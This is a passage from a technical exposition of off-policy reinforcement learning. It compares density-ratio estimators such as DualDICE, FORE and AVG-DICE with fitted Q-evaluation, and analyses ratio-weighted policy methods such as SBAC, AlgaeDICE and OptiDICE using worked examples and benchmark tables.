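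By the same argument, the test function to include for the performance-difference lemma is $V^\pi - V^\mu$, because the expected advantages $A^\mu(s,\pi)$ add up to this difference along $\pi$'s path. In the example, it is $-0.638$ in $s_0$ and $-1.40$ in $s_1$. With $w=1$, the violation is $0.072\times(-1.40) = -0.101$, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives $-1.008$. This is the surrogate's whole error, the true change of $-0.638$ minus the predicted gain of 0.370.

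In a simulated taxi task with 2,000 states, Liu and colleagues' estimates were almost as accurate as averages over trajectories from the target policy. Longer trajectories made their estimates more accurate but made estimates based on products of action ratios less accurate. Simulated pendulum and traffic-light tasks gave similar results. The taxi test was fairly easy, however, because the behaviour policy was a mixture of the target policy, which had trained for 1,000 iterations, and the policy from iteration 950.

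The loss contains the action ratio $\rho$, so computing it requires $\mu$'s action probabilities. With hospital records we would have to estimate these probabilities, and any error in the estimates would affect the loss term for every transition.

### DualDICE and its change of variables

DualDICE, which Nachum and others introduced in 2019, needs no action probabilities from $\mu$. It estimates the state-action ratio

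$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^\mu(s,a)} = w(s)\,\rho(s,a),$$

where $d(s,a)$ is the visitation distribution over states and actions together. The starting point is a problem that has this ratio as its solution:

$$\min_x\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\mu}\big[x(s,a)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[x(s,a)\big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero for each state and action gives $d^\mu x = d^\pi$. But the second average needs samples from $\pi$. DualDICE removes it by writing $x$ in terms of another function $\nu$:

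$$x(s,a) = \nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P,\,a'\sim\pi}\big[\nu(s',a')\big].$$

Along $\pi$'s path, the later values of $\nu$ cancel, as in the proof of the performance-difference lemma, and only the start survives:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[x(s,a)] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim p_0,\,a_0\sim\pi}[\nu(s_0,a_0)].$$

The problem becomes

$$\min_\nu\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\mu}\Big[\big(\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]\big)^2\Big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s_0,a_0)].$$

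The estimate uses only logged transitions, starting states, and actions that we sample from $\pi$. The log may contain data from several unknown policies, in which case the estimated ratio is relative to the log's own distribution.

One obstacle remains, because there is again an expectation inside a square. The identity $\tfrac12x^2 = \max_u(ux-\tfrac12u^2)$ removes it at the price of a second unknown function:

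$$\min_\nu\max_u\;\mathbb{E}_{d^\mu}\Big[u(s,a)\big(\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\nu(s',a')\big)-\tfrac12u(s,a)^2\Big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s_0,a_0)].$$

At the solution, $u(s,a)$ is the state-action ratio. Averaging it over the logged actions in a state gives the state ratio. In $s_1$, the state-action ratio is 2 for $c$, which is 90% of the logged actions, and 72 for $d$, which is the other 10%, so the state ratio is $0.9\times2+0.1\times72 = 9$.

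The auxiliary function $\nu$ is the action value that $\pi$ would have if the ratio itself were the reward, so it can be up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest ratio. For action $b$ in $s_0$, $\nu$ is 68.6, and the method has to subtract 59.6 to recover the ratio of 9. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the ratio becomes a small difference between increasingly large numbers, so a modest relative error in $\nu$ can make the estimated ratio badly wrong.

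### The common saddle point

Later work showed that these estimators are close relatives. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, credit Yang and others (2020) with deriving the family from a single linear programme. Its objective is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_0,\pi)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{d^\mu}\big[w(s,a)\big(r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi)-Q(s,a)\big)\big],$$

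and the methods look for a *saddle point*, a pair $(w,Q)$ at which one function minimises the expression while the other maximises it. If $w$ is the true ratio, all the terms in $Q$ cancel by the flow equation and the reweighted reward remains. If $Q$ is the true $Q^\pi$, the expression in the inner brackets averages to zero and the first term gives the answer, whatever $w$ is. Either way, the result is $(1-\gamma)J(\pi)$.

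Statisticians call such an estimate *doubly robust*. Van der Laan and Kallus bound its error by the product of the error in the ratio and the Bellman error of $Q$. If we wrongly set $w(s_1)=1$ in the example and also use $Q^\mu$ in place of $Q^\pi$, the estimate is still exactly 0.424, because $Q^\mu$ violates $\pi$'s Bellman equation only at $b$ in $s_0$, where the ratio is correct.

Minimax weight learning, from Uehara and others (2020), drops the reward and looks for weights that satisfy

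$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\mu}\big[w(s,a)\big(f(s,a)-\gamma f(s',\pi)\big)\big] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s_0,\pi)\big]$$

as closely as possible for every $f$ in a test class. It resembles the method of Liu and colleagues, but it works with state-action pairs and so doesn't need $\mu$'s probabilities. Exchanging the roles gives minimax Q-learning, which fits $Q$ and uses candidate ratios as the test functions.

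DualDICE adds the quadratic penalty on the weights. GenDICE (2020) measures the mismatch in flow with a divergence between distributions and constrains the weights to average 1. According to Che and colleagues, GenDICE is more stable than DualDICE at high discount factors, but its objective is no longer convex in one unknown and concave in the other, so gradient methods may circle or diverge. GradientDICE (2020) uses a weighted squared norm instead, which restores that structure and guarantees convergence for linear models. Yang and others compared the possible regularisers and constraints and recommended the version called BestDICE.

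GenDICE's extra constraint, that the weights average to 1, is redundant in theory with discounting. If $f=1$ everywhere, the flow condition reduces to $(1-\gamma)(\mathbb{E}_{d^\mu}[w]-1)=0$, which already implies it. But when $\gamma$ is close to 1, the factor $1-\gamma$ makes violations small. At $\gamma=0.99$, weights that are all 50% too large violate the condition by only 0.005, which sampling noise can easily hide. Without discounting, the condition holds for any weights, and any multiple of the true ratio, including zero, satisfies the flow equation. Liu and colleagues found that dividing the weights by their average during training helped even in the discounted case.

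### Replacing the saddle point with regression

AVG-DICE uses the fact that a state ratio is an average of prefix ratios. It labels every logged state with $\gamma^t\rho_{<t}$, fits a regression that predicts the label from the state, and multiplies the prediction by $(1-\gamma)\,n/K$, where $n$ is the number of transitions and $K$ the number of trajectories. In the example, the labels are 1 for $s_0$ and $0.9\times9 = 8.1$ for $s_1$. Multiplying them by $0.1\times1.1$ gives the ratios for the equally weighted log, 0.11 and 0.891. AVG-DICE doesn't train against a second function, but it again requires $\mu$'s action probabilities.

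Che and colleagues prove that the average label in each state leads to a consistent estimate of the ratio, and that reweighting the log with it gives unbiased averages. Their proof also shows that taking a separate average for each state does not reduce the noise. Multiplying each state's average label by its number of visits restores the sum of the labels, so for any function of the state, the reweighted average is the ordinary prefix-ratio estimate. Any reduction in variance must come from the regression, which smooths the labels across similar states, or from its penalties.

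AVG-DICE was tested on classic control problems and simulated robots, using logs of 4,000 transitions in 100-step trajectories, with $\gamma=0.95$. The behaviour policy mixed the target policy with 30% random choices for discrete actions and had twice the target policy's variance for continuous ones. AVG-DICE had the smallest error in the estimated return on most tasks, sometimes by orders of magnitude, and matched the best alternatives on Hopper and CartPole. However, its parameters were tuned for this exact setting by minimising the true error, which can't be measured from a log alone. BestDICE and SR-DICE, a method based on predicted future states, kept their published settings.

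When the discount factor changed without retuning, AVG-DICE fell behind both SR-DICE and off-policy temporal-difference learning. Che and colleagues attribute this to the labels, all of which change with $\gamma$. Accuracy also fell on three robots when trajectories grew to 200 steps. The researchers suggest that labels late in a trajectory become tiny, or that 4,000 transitions then contain too few trajectories.

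The variance of the labels may matter more than their size. If a Gaussian policy has six action dimensions, as the walking robot's does, and the behaviour policy doubles the variance in each, the squared action ratio averages $(4/3)^3 = 2.37$ per step. After ten steps, the effective sample size is about 1/5,600 of the actual one. The log has only 40 trajectories, so most later labels must be close to zero. This would fit another reported result, that the model learned only on CartPole when trained without a penalty pushing the weights towards an average of 1.

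That penalty's target is also slightly wrong. A log that stops when an episode ends omits the discounted visits to the end state, so the correct weights average less than 1 over the log, and 0.181 in the two-state example. With $\gamma=0.95$ and 100 steps, the missing share is 0.6%, but with $\gamma=0.99$ it would be 37%, which could add to the method's sensitivity to the discount factor.

*Fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation* (FORE), the method of van der Laan and Kallus, turns repeated substitution into a series of regressions. It starts with equal weights on all logged state-action pairs. Each round combines two samples: starting states, with a total weight of $1-\gamma$, and the next states of logged transitions, with a total weight of $\gamma$ divided according to the current weights. The actions in both samples are drawn from $\pi$. The combined sample approximates $d^\pi$ better than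 the current weighted data does. A standard learner then estimates the ratio of its density to that of the logged data, which gives the weights for the next round.

Each fitted ratio is an exponential divided by its average over the log, so the weights are always positive and average to 1. If the model can represent the true ratio and the averages are exact, each round multiplies the KL error by at most $\gamma$. The model need not represent the intermediate ratios exactly. Minimax methods also need a test class that can detect the errors of every candidate ratio, which is a much stronger requirement. However, FORE assumes that the true ratio is positive wherever there are data, which fails for a deterministic policy that never takes some of the logged actions.

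*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) computes the ratio for a new policy without further training. It uses a model that has already learned, for a family of policies, the density of each policy's future visits to any state and action. The ratio is $1-\gamma$ times this density, averaged over starting points. The model approximates the density by an inner product of two learned vectors, one for the starting point and policy and one for the later state and action. The accuracy of this compressed approximation limits the accuracy of the ratio.

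### Comparisons with fitted Q-evaluation

The main alternative to estimating a ratio is *fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE), which estimates $Q^\pi$ by repeated regression. Each round fits a function to predict the logged reward plus $\gamma$ times the previous round's value for the next state and $\pi$'s action there. The estimated return is the average fitted value at the initial states. The fitted function is the kind of off-policy critic that the mirrored form of the performance-difference lemma requires.

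In the experiments of Che and colleagues, most ratio estimators were less accurate than off-policy temporal-difference learning, a close relative of FQE. SR-DICE was the only existing ratio estimator that came close. They note that this agrees with a 2021 study by Fujimoto and others, in which SR-DICE performed better than the other ratio estimators but worse than a deep temporal-difference critic.

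Van der Laan and Kallus built examples in which FQE fails even though its model contains the true $Q^\pi$. In one, the state and action are single numbers with Gaussian noise. The table gives the root mean squared error of the value estimated from 10,000 transitions, over 300 repetitions. All the ratio methods used the same three-parameter model, which contained the true ratio.

| Method | Error |
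|---|---|
| FQE, linear model | 41,800 |
| DualDICE, reweighted rewards | 0.543 |
| FORE, reweighted rewards | 0.428 |
| Minimax weight learning, reweighted rewards | 0.319 |
| FQE with regression weights from FORE | 0.052 |
| Minimax Q-learning | 0.025 |

Each round of plain FQE multiplied part of the previous error by 1.22, because the regression fits best where the log has the most data, while the errors spread along $\pi$'s transitions. Weighting the same regression by the estimated ratio reduced the factor to 0.68, and the method converged. The ratio was more useful for stabilising the critic than for reweighting rewards directly, which gave an error eight times as large. FORE had the most accurate ratio but not the most accurate reweighted return. This is possible because only some errors in the ratio affect the return, as the result about $L(w,V^\pi)$ implies.

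*Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (Biswas, Li and Zhu, 2026) compares three ratio estimators with its own method, Mixed-AC, which uses action ratios but no state ratio. Mixed-AC fits a value function so that its one-step and two-step Bellman errors average to zero when weighted by learned test functions. The comparison covers two simulations and four robot-arm tasks, each run 100 times with $\gamma=0.9$. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated return.

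| Task | DualDICE | GenDICE | BestDICE | Mixed-AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, state fully observed | 0.120 | 1.783 | 0.004 | 0.047 |
| Simulation, state partly observed | 0.126 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Opening a door | 0.641 | 0.125 | 0.436 | 0.115 |
| Opening a drawer | 0.165 | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.077 |
| Pressing a button | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| Opening a tap | 0.826 | 0.324 | 0.693 | 0.159 |

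GenDICE was the best of the three ratio estimators on five tasks and by far the worst on the other, where its error was more than 400 times that of BestDICE. This table therefore can't be used to tell which of the three to trust on a new log. Mixed-AC had the lowest error on the same five tasks, although its lead over GenDICE on the door and drawer tasks was within the noise.

Biswas and colleagues scored FQE on a different quantity, the value of individual states, so their results can't be used to rank it against the ratio estimators. FQE's error was 0.018 in the fully observed simulation, compared with 0.144 for Mixed-AC. FQE did worse than Mixed-AC on the robot tasks, with an error of 0.695 compared with 0.084 for opening the door.

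These studies give little reason to prefer a ratio to a good critic when the only goal is to estimate a return. There is a stronger case for using the ratio to weight something else, such as the regression in FQE or the advantages in the performance-difference lemma, which require a critic only for $\mu$.

### Checking an estimated ratio

The easiest check is whether the weights average to 1 over the log, after allowing for any visits that the log leaves out. A clear departure from 1 means something is wrong, but an average of 1 is weak evidence that the weights are right, because setting $w=1$ everywhere also passes. If a method divides its weights by their average, the check is informative only before that step, because the rescaled weights average 1 however poor the original ones were. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, rescale this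 way after clipping learned weights to a fixed range, and use the result to correct the starting states of short simulated runs. It also helps to record how many weights the clipping changed, because the correction is deliberately incomplete for each of them.

A better check is whether the flow balances on held-out trajectories. This check computes both sides of the flow condition for a function $f$ not used in training and compares the gap with its standard error. In the two-state example, with $w=1$ and the function that is 1 in $s_1$, the weighted visits are 0.009 and the weighted arrivals are 0.081. With 1,000 held-out episodes, the gap of 0.072 is more than ten standard errors, so the check would easily detect the surrogate's error.

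The result depends on the choice of test functions. If every test function has the same value in $s_1$ as in the end state, then $w=1$ balances perfectly, since $\pi$ and $\mu$ differ only in how they divide their visits between these two states. A kernel that is too wide has nearly the same effect, because it treats distinct states as similar. With such a test class, training can reach zero loss at a wrong ratio, and checking the ratio afterwards with the same class would not reveal the error.

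Good choices of $f$ are functions that matter for the final estimate, such as an estimated $V^\pi$ for the return or an estimated $V^\pi-V^\mu$ for the improvement over $\mu$. The gap then approximates the resulting error multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Even a small gap can be important, since at $\gamma=0.99$ a gap of 0.001 corresponds to an error of about 0.1 in the return.

Saddle-point methods need a further check, because a small training loss can mean either that the ratio is accurate or that the test function no longer detects the ratio's errors. Training a new test function against the finished ratio on separate data can distinguish the two cases. Repeating the procedure from several random starts shows how much the estimate depends on the optimisation.

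The weights in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) correct only the choice of action within a state, even though DICE stands for "distribution correction estimation". Users have to extract the state ratio in a separate step, so it helps to check which ratio a method estimates before using its weights.

Even with these checks, it is still hard to choose an estimator's settings from a log. Biswas and colleagues tried several criteria for choosing, from logged data alone, how much weight Mixed-AC should give to two-step errors, and none reliably picked the most accurate setting. Held-out trajectories also come from $\mu$, so they can reveal a wrong weight on a state that $\mu$ visits, but not a missing state that only $\pi$ would reach.

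## Policy updates weighted by the estimated ratio

The obvious way to use an estimated state ratio is to put it into the performance-difference lemma and look for the policy with the largest predicted improvement:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\mu,\,a\sim\pi}\big[w(s)\,A^\mu(s,a)\big].$$

The ratio changes whenever the policy does, so algorithms usually estimate $w$ for the current policy, hold it fixed during an update, and then estimate it again. With fixed weights, the ratio sometimes makes no difference.

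### When state weights matter

Suppose the policy can choose freely in each state, as a table of probabilities can. State $s$ then contributes $w(s)$ times its expected advantage, so the same action is best for any positive $w(s)$. In the two-state example, the best policy chooses $b$ and then $c$ for any positive weights. This is the greedy policy for $Q^\mu$, which we could have found without a ratio.

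Weights do matter when an update improves the policy in one state but worsens it in another, as happens when a network shares parameters between states. The earlier example made such an update to a policy that already chose $b$ and $c$ 90% of the time. The return fell, but the estimated change was positive under the logged state weights. Weighting $s_1$ by the correct ratio of 9 makes the estimate negative.

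A penalty for leaving the behaviour policy also makes the weights matter. If we subtract $\lambda$ times the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$ in each state, the best policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(w(s)\,A^\mu(s,a)/\lambda\big),$$

so the ratio sets the size of the step. With $\lambda=1$ in $s_1$, a ratio of 1 multiplies the odds of $c$ over $d$ by about 7, and a ratio of 9 multiplies them by about 66 million. A limit on the average divergence has a similar effect, because the weights then decide which states use up most of the allowance.

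Finally, weights matter if we differentiate them. The full gradient of the return is

$$\nabla J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\mu}\big[w(s)\,\nabla A^\mu(s,\pi)+A^\mu(s,\pi)\,\nabla w(s)\big],$$

and an update with frozen weights keeps only the first term. It has the reweighting channel described earlier but lacks the credit-routing channel, which at the harmful candidate $\pi$ turned a predicted gain of $0.62\varepsilon$ from choosing $b$ more often into the true loss of $0.64\varepsilon$. A better ratio can't make up for this, because $w(s_0)$ is already correct at 1.

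The policy gradient theorem gives the same gradient without $\nabla w$, by replacing the critic:

$$\nabla J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\mu}\Big[w(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)\Big].$$

Here $Q^\pi$, which accounts for the policy's later actions, is 0.36 for $b$ and 1 for $a$, and the difference is the missing $-0.64$. Computing the true gradient therefore requires either differentiating the ratio or estimating $Q^\pi$ off-policy. A method that freezes $w$ and keeps $Q^\mu$ avoids both, but it does not follow the gradient of the return. If the policy can be chosen freely in each state, the method can do no better than one greedy step from $\mu$.

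### Adding the ratio to the policy gradient

*Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) estimates the second formula from a fixed log. The method weights each logged action by the state ratio and the action ratio, and learns an off-policy critic for $Q^\pi$. An earlier method, Off-PAC (Degris and others, 2012), uses the same formula without the state ratio. Several well-known off-policy algorithms build on Off-PAC's version of the gradient.

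A small example shows how badly that omission can go wrong. From the start, the behaviour policy moves to state $x$ or state $y$ with equal probability, while every candidate policy always moves to $x$. In $x$, going left is worth 1 and going right is worth ½. In $y$, left is worth 0 and right is worth ½. The candidate must use the same probability $p$ of going left in both states, because its representation can't tell them apart. Without the state ratio, the gradient with respect to $p$ is

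$$\tfrac12\big(1-\tfrac12\big)+\tfrac12\big(0-\tfrac12\big)=0$$

for every $p$, even with a perfect critic, so learning never starts. The correct ratios are 2 for $x$ and 0 for $y$, and they give a gradient of ½. (The paper prints $(1+p)/4$, which doesn't match its own value function, $(1+p)/2$. Both gradients point towards the best policy, $p=1$.) A policy that could treat $x$ and $y$ separately would have learned to go left in $x$ either way.

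A policy may also try actions during learning that $\mu$ never takes. Liu and colleagues handle this by changing the model of the environment so that any such action leads to an absorbing state with no reward. If rewards are never negative, this change cannot raise a policy's value. It also leaves the best policy's value unchanged if $\mu$ sometimes takes each action that the best policy takes. This is a simple form of pessimism, but it treats an action that $\mu$ took once in a million steps as fully known.

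Their theorem limits the average squared gradient over $K$ updates. Leaving out constants, the bound is

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{K}+\frac{G^2}{\mu_{\min}^2}\cdot\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\varepsilon_{w,k}^2V_{\max}^2+\varepsilon_{Q,k}^2\big(\sigma_w^2+\varepsilon_{w,k}^2\big)\Big).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{w,k}$ and $\varepsilon_{Q,k}$ are the root-mean-square errors of the ratio and the critic at update $k$, $\sigma_w^2$ is the mean squared ratio, $G$ limits how fast the policy's probabilities change with its parameters, and $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that the behaviour policy gives any action. The first part approaches zero as the number of updates grows. The second remains as long as the estimates have errors, and $\mu_{\min} = 0.1$ multiplies it by 100. Critic errors also have a larger effect when the ratio is large.

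The theorem guarantees that the algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is small, which is weaker than safe policy improvement. If a method started from $\mu$ and took small steps along exact gradients, its performance could only increase, but with estimated gradients the theorem does not rule out a final policy that performs worse than $\mu$.

The correction helped in both experiments. On cart-pole, the corrected method learned a much better policy from 500 episodes of random actions, which score 22 out of 200. The second experiment used a simulator of HIV treatment, where the policy decides every five days which of two types of drug to give. The data came from a half-trained policy that made 30% of its choices at random. Off-PAC barely improved on that policy, while the corrected method found a much better one. On both tasks, the two methods performed almost equally at first, and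 the gap widened as the policy moved away from the data, as one would expect if the state ratio was the cause.

Results still varied a lot between runs, and the last policy of a run was not always good. Liu and colleagues therefore saved policies during training and estimated their returns with a second log from $\mu$ and the kernel ratio estimator. On two such logs, the estimates had correlations of 0.80 and 0.71 with the true returns, and the policy with the highest estimate was better than any policy Off-PAC had found.

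### Keeping the critic for the behaviour policy

Soft Behavior-regularized Actor Critic (SBAC), the algorithm of Xu and colleagues, uses the ratio but avoids the off-policy critic. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\mu,\,a\sim\pi}\big[w(s)\,Q^\mu(s,a)+\lambda\log\mu(a\mid s)\big].$$

The state value $V^\mu(s)$ disappears because it doesn't depend on the action. The logarithm is very negative for actions that $\mu$ rarely takes, so it pushes the policy back towards the logged actions.

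SBAC first clones $\mu$ from the log and fits $Q^\mu$ using the logged next actions, then keeps both fixed. It then alternates between improving its estimate of $w$ for the current policy and using that estimate to improve the policy. A separate network estimates the ratio, and the policy update treats its output as constant, so SBAC follows the frozen-weight direction rather than the gradient of the return. The ratio affects the result only through shared parameters and the balance with the penalty.

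Dividing the objective in each state by $w(s)$ shows that balance. The algorithm then maximises $Q^\mu$ with a penalty of strength $\lambda/w(s)$, which is weaker where $\pi$ goes more often than $\mu$ did. Xu and colleagues describe this as allowing more freedom in states of high confidence. I think it is closer to allowing more freedom in states of low confidence, because a large ratio means that the log has few visits to a state relative to how often the new policy will visit it.

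In the two-state example, weighting by the correct ratio can make the penalty too weak to stop a critic error in the state with the least data. Suppose the critic again values $d$ at 2.2 instead of 0 and is otherwise correct, and let $\lambda=0.2$. SBAC learns to choose $b$ in $s_0$, which raises the ratio in $s_1$ to 10. In $s_1$, $c$ then scores $10\times2+0.2\ln0.9=19.98$ and $d$ scores $10\times2.2+0.2\ln0.1=21.54$, so the policy chooses $d$ and earns nothing. With $w=1$, the scores are 1.98 and 1.74, so the policy chooses $c$ and earns 1.8.

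### The ratio estimate and the lower bound

SBAC estimates the ratio by asking it to satisfy

$$w(s')=(1-\gamma)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\mid s'}\big[\rho(s,a)\,w(s)\big],$$

where the average is over the logged transitions that lead to $s'$. A kernel loss, similar to the one in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, measures how far the two sides are apart. For $s_1$ the right-hand side is $0.1+0.9\times9=8.2$, even if $w(s_0)$ has its correct value of 1. The true ratio is 9.

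The first term is wrong. It should be the share of visits to $s'$ that were starts, which is zero for $s_1$. The paper's appendix derives the flow equation correctly but then sums it over all states, which turns the start term into the constant $1-\gamma$. The result holds on average, but the algorithm applies it to each state separately. In effect, the algorithm estimates the ratio for a process that restarts from logged states instead of real starting states, which pulls the estimates towards 1. The algorithm also clips $\log w$ at 2, so no ratio can exceed about 7.4. In this case, the lemma still predicts a loss for the candidate $\pi$ with either 8.2 or 7.4 in place of 9 (0.54 or 0.44, where the true loss is 0.64).

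The claimed guarantee has bigger problems. Xu and colleagues argue that since $\mu(a\mid s)\le1$, its logarithm is never positive and the objective is a lower bound on the improvement over $\mu$. But all of their experiments use continuous actions, for which $\mu(a\mid s)$ is a density and can be larger than 1. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a peak density of about 4, whose logarithm is $+1.4$. With six independent dimensions like this, the logarithm at the peak is $+8.3$.

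With discrete actions the expression is a lower bound, but maximising it doesn't guarantee an improvement. The trust-region bounds are zero at $\pi=\mu$, so their maximum can't be negative. SBAC's penalty is negative at $\mu$ whenever $\mu$ is random, so the expression's maximum can be negative. In the example with $\lambda=0.5$ and every quantity exact, $a$ scores 0.95 in $s_0$ and $b$ scores 0.47. The policy therefore always chooses $a$ and earns 1, which is less than the behaviour policy's 1.062. In practice, neither $w$ nor $Q^\mu$ is exact, and the argument includes no term for their errors.

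### How SBAC performed

The benchmark results are much better than the theory. The table gives average scores over three simulated robots from D4RL. CQL (conservative Q-learning) and Fisher-BRC lower the critic's value estimates for actions outside the log, and AlgaeDICE penalises changes in the visitation distribution.

| Source of the log | SBAC | CQL | Fisher-BRC | AlgaeDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
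| Random policy | 15.6 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 0.4 |
| Partly trained policy | 77.4 | 60.5 | 73.2 | −0.2 |
| Replay of earlier training | 75.1 | 40.5 | 40.2 | −0.1 |
| Partly trained and expert | 106.1 | 90.7 | 103.6 | 0.2 |
| Expert | 108.2 | 122.9 | 107.9 | – |
| Mean | 76.4 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 0.1 |

More than four fifths of SBAC's lead over Fisher-BRC comes from the three replay logs. Xu and colleagues took the competitors' scores from other papers, so differences in set-up may also explain part of the lead. On four harder tasks that use a simulated hand and human demonstrations, SBAC averaged 24.3 and CQL averaged 16.9.

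Removing $w$ while leaving everything else unchanged, including $\lambda$, lowered SBAC's learning curves. Also replacing $Q^\mu$ with $Q^\pi$ made training less stable, and that version did worse than SBAC too. The first comparison is the relevant one for the ratio, but $w$ also changes the strength of the penalty, so part of the gain could come from a penalty strength that happened to suit the tasks better. Tuning $\lambda$ for the version without $w$ would have separated this effect from the benefit of weighting by the ratio.

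### Optimising over visitation distributions

The other approach is to make the visitation distribution part of the optimisation, so that nobody has to freeze it. AlgaeDICE and OptiDICE both start from

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}[r(s,a)]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\mu}\big[f\big(w(s,a)\big)\big],$$

where $w(s,a)$ is the state-action ratio and $f$ is a convex function, such as $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$, that penalises ratios far from 1. The penalty is smallest at $\pi=\mu$. An exact maximiser therefore can't have a lower return than $\mu$, which is the property that SBAC's objective lacks.

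Nachum, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *AlgaeDICE*, remove the average over $d^\pi$ with the same change of variables as DualDICE. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\min_\nu\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(s_0,a_0)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\mu}\Big[f_*\Big(\frac{r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]-\nu(s,a)}{\lambda}\Big)\Big],$$

where $f_*$ is the convex conjugate of $f$, and $a_0$ and $a'$ come from $\pi$. They prove that once $\nu$ is optimal, the gradient with respect to $\pi$ is exactly the policy gradient for the reward $r-\lambda f'(w)$. The function $\nu$ then plays the role of $Q^\pi$, and the ratio enters without anyone computing it separately. With $f(x)=\tfrac12x^2$, the reward falls by $\lambda$ times the ratio. For the candidate $\pi$, that is a fine of $72\lambda$ each time it chooses $d$.

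A random policy scores about 0 on D4RL, so AlgaeDICE's average of 0.1 means it learned essentially nothing, even from logs that were half expert data. This is consistent with the original paper, which tested AlgaeDICE on a fixed log only in a small grid world, where Nachum and colleagues could solve for $\nu$ exactly with matrix operations. In the robot experiments, AlgaeDICE roughly matched standard methods, but it kept collecting new data.

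The failure has several plausible causes, but no controlled experiment in these papers separates them. Xu and colleagues blame the unstable max-min problem. *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) points out that ratio estimators assume a fixed target policy and good coverage, whereas a policy in training keeps changing and may choose a first action unlike any in the data. The objective contains $\nu(s_0,a_0)$ and $\nu(s',a')$ for such actions, and the logged data can't correct these values. The practical version also departs from the theorem. It puts a single sampled next state inside a square, which biases the gradient, and it passes only 5% of the gradient through the next state's value.

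OptiDICE, by Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *OptiDICE*, avoids unseen actions by dropping the policy from the optimisation. It looks directly for the best distribution $d(s,a)$ that satisfies the flow equation, with one multiplier $\nu(s)$ per state. For a given $\nu$, the best ratio has a closed form:

$$w(s,a)=\max\Big(0,\,(f')^{-1}\big(e_\nu(s,a)/\lambda\big)\Big),\qquad e_\nu(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s).$$

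The quantity $e_\nu$ resembles an advantage, and actions for which it is higher get more weight. Substituting the formula leaves a single convex minimisation over $\nu$, which needs only starting states and logged transitions. (With one sampled next state per transition, the objective is too high in random environments and exact in deterministic ones.)

In the two-state example, with $f(x)=\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the exact solution gives $d$ a weight of zero. The resulting policy chooses $b$ 47% of the time and then always chooses $c$, for a return of 1.378. The method computes the ratio in $s_1$, which is 4.7, together with the policy.

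The last step gives up some of this. The natural way to turn the weights into a policy is to imitate the logged actions in proportion to $w(s,a)$, but this trains the policy only on states that the optimal policy visits, and the log may contain few of them. Lee and colleagues found that it worked poorly. They instead fit the policy to the optimal action probabilities on all the logged states, weighting each state by how often it appears in the log. A tabular policy would be the same under either method. A network that can't match the optimal probabilities in every state will be less accurate in states that $\mu$ rarely visited, which may be the ones the new policy visits most.

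### What later versions lost and recovered

OptiDICE did well on D4RL when it appeared but later fell behind other methods on large continuous tasks. Part of the difficulty is that $\nu$ appears twice in $e_\nu$, for the current state and for the next one, and the two gradients can conflict. According to *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, two successors, f-DVL and ODICE, reached state-of-the-art scores by changing the gradient. f-DVL ignores the next state's gradient, which makes it a *semi-gradient* method, while ODICE keeps only the part of that gradient orthogonal to the current state's gradient. Both also replace the starting states with logged states.

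The change has a side effect. In the simplest semi-gradient version, a separate critic $Q$ supplies the reward plus the next state's value, and $\nu$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\mu}\Big[\nu(s)+\lambda f_0^*\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-\nu(s)}{\lambda}\Big)\Big],$$

where $f_0^*$ is the conjugate of $f$ restricted to non-negative ratios. The derivative of $f_0^*$ is the weight $w(s,a)$, so setting the derivative with respect to $\nu(s)$ to zero gives

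$$\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,w(s,a)=1$$

in every state. But the left-hand side is the state ratio. A method designed to estimate changes in the visited states has therefore ended up assuming that there are none, just as the surrogate does. The weights are ordinary action ratios and violate the flow equation. The paper finds that f-DVL's weights are a constant multiple of action ratios, while ODICE's lie somewhere between action ratios and true state-action ratios.

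This may be part of why the methods train well. In OptiDICE, every action in a logged state can get zero weight if the optimal policy avoids that state, and the policy being trained then learns nothing there. This can't happen when the weights average 1 in each state. On small random MDPs, where the policy's action probabilities can be set independently in each state, the original and modified gradients performed about equally well once tuned.

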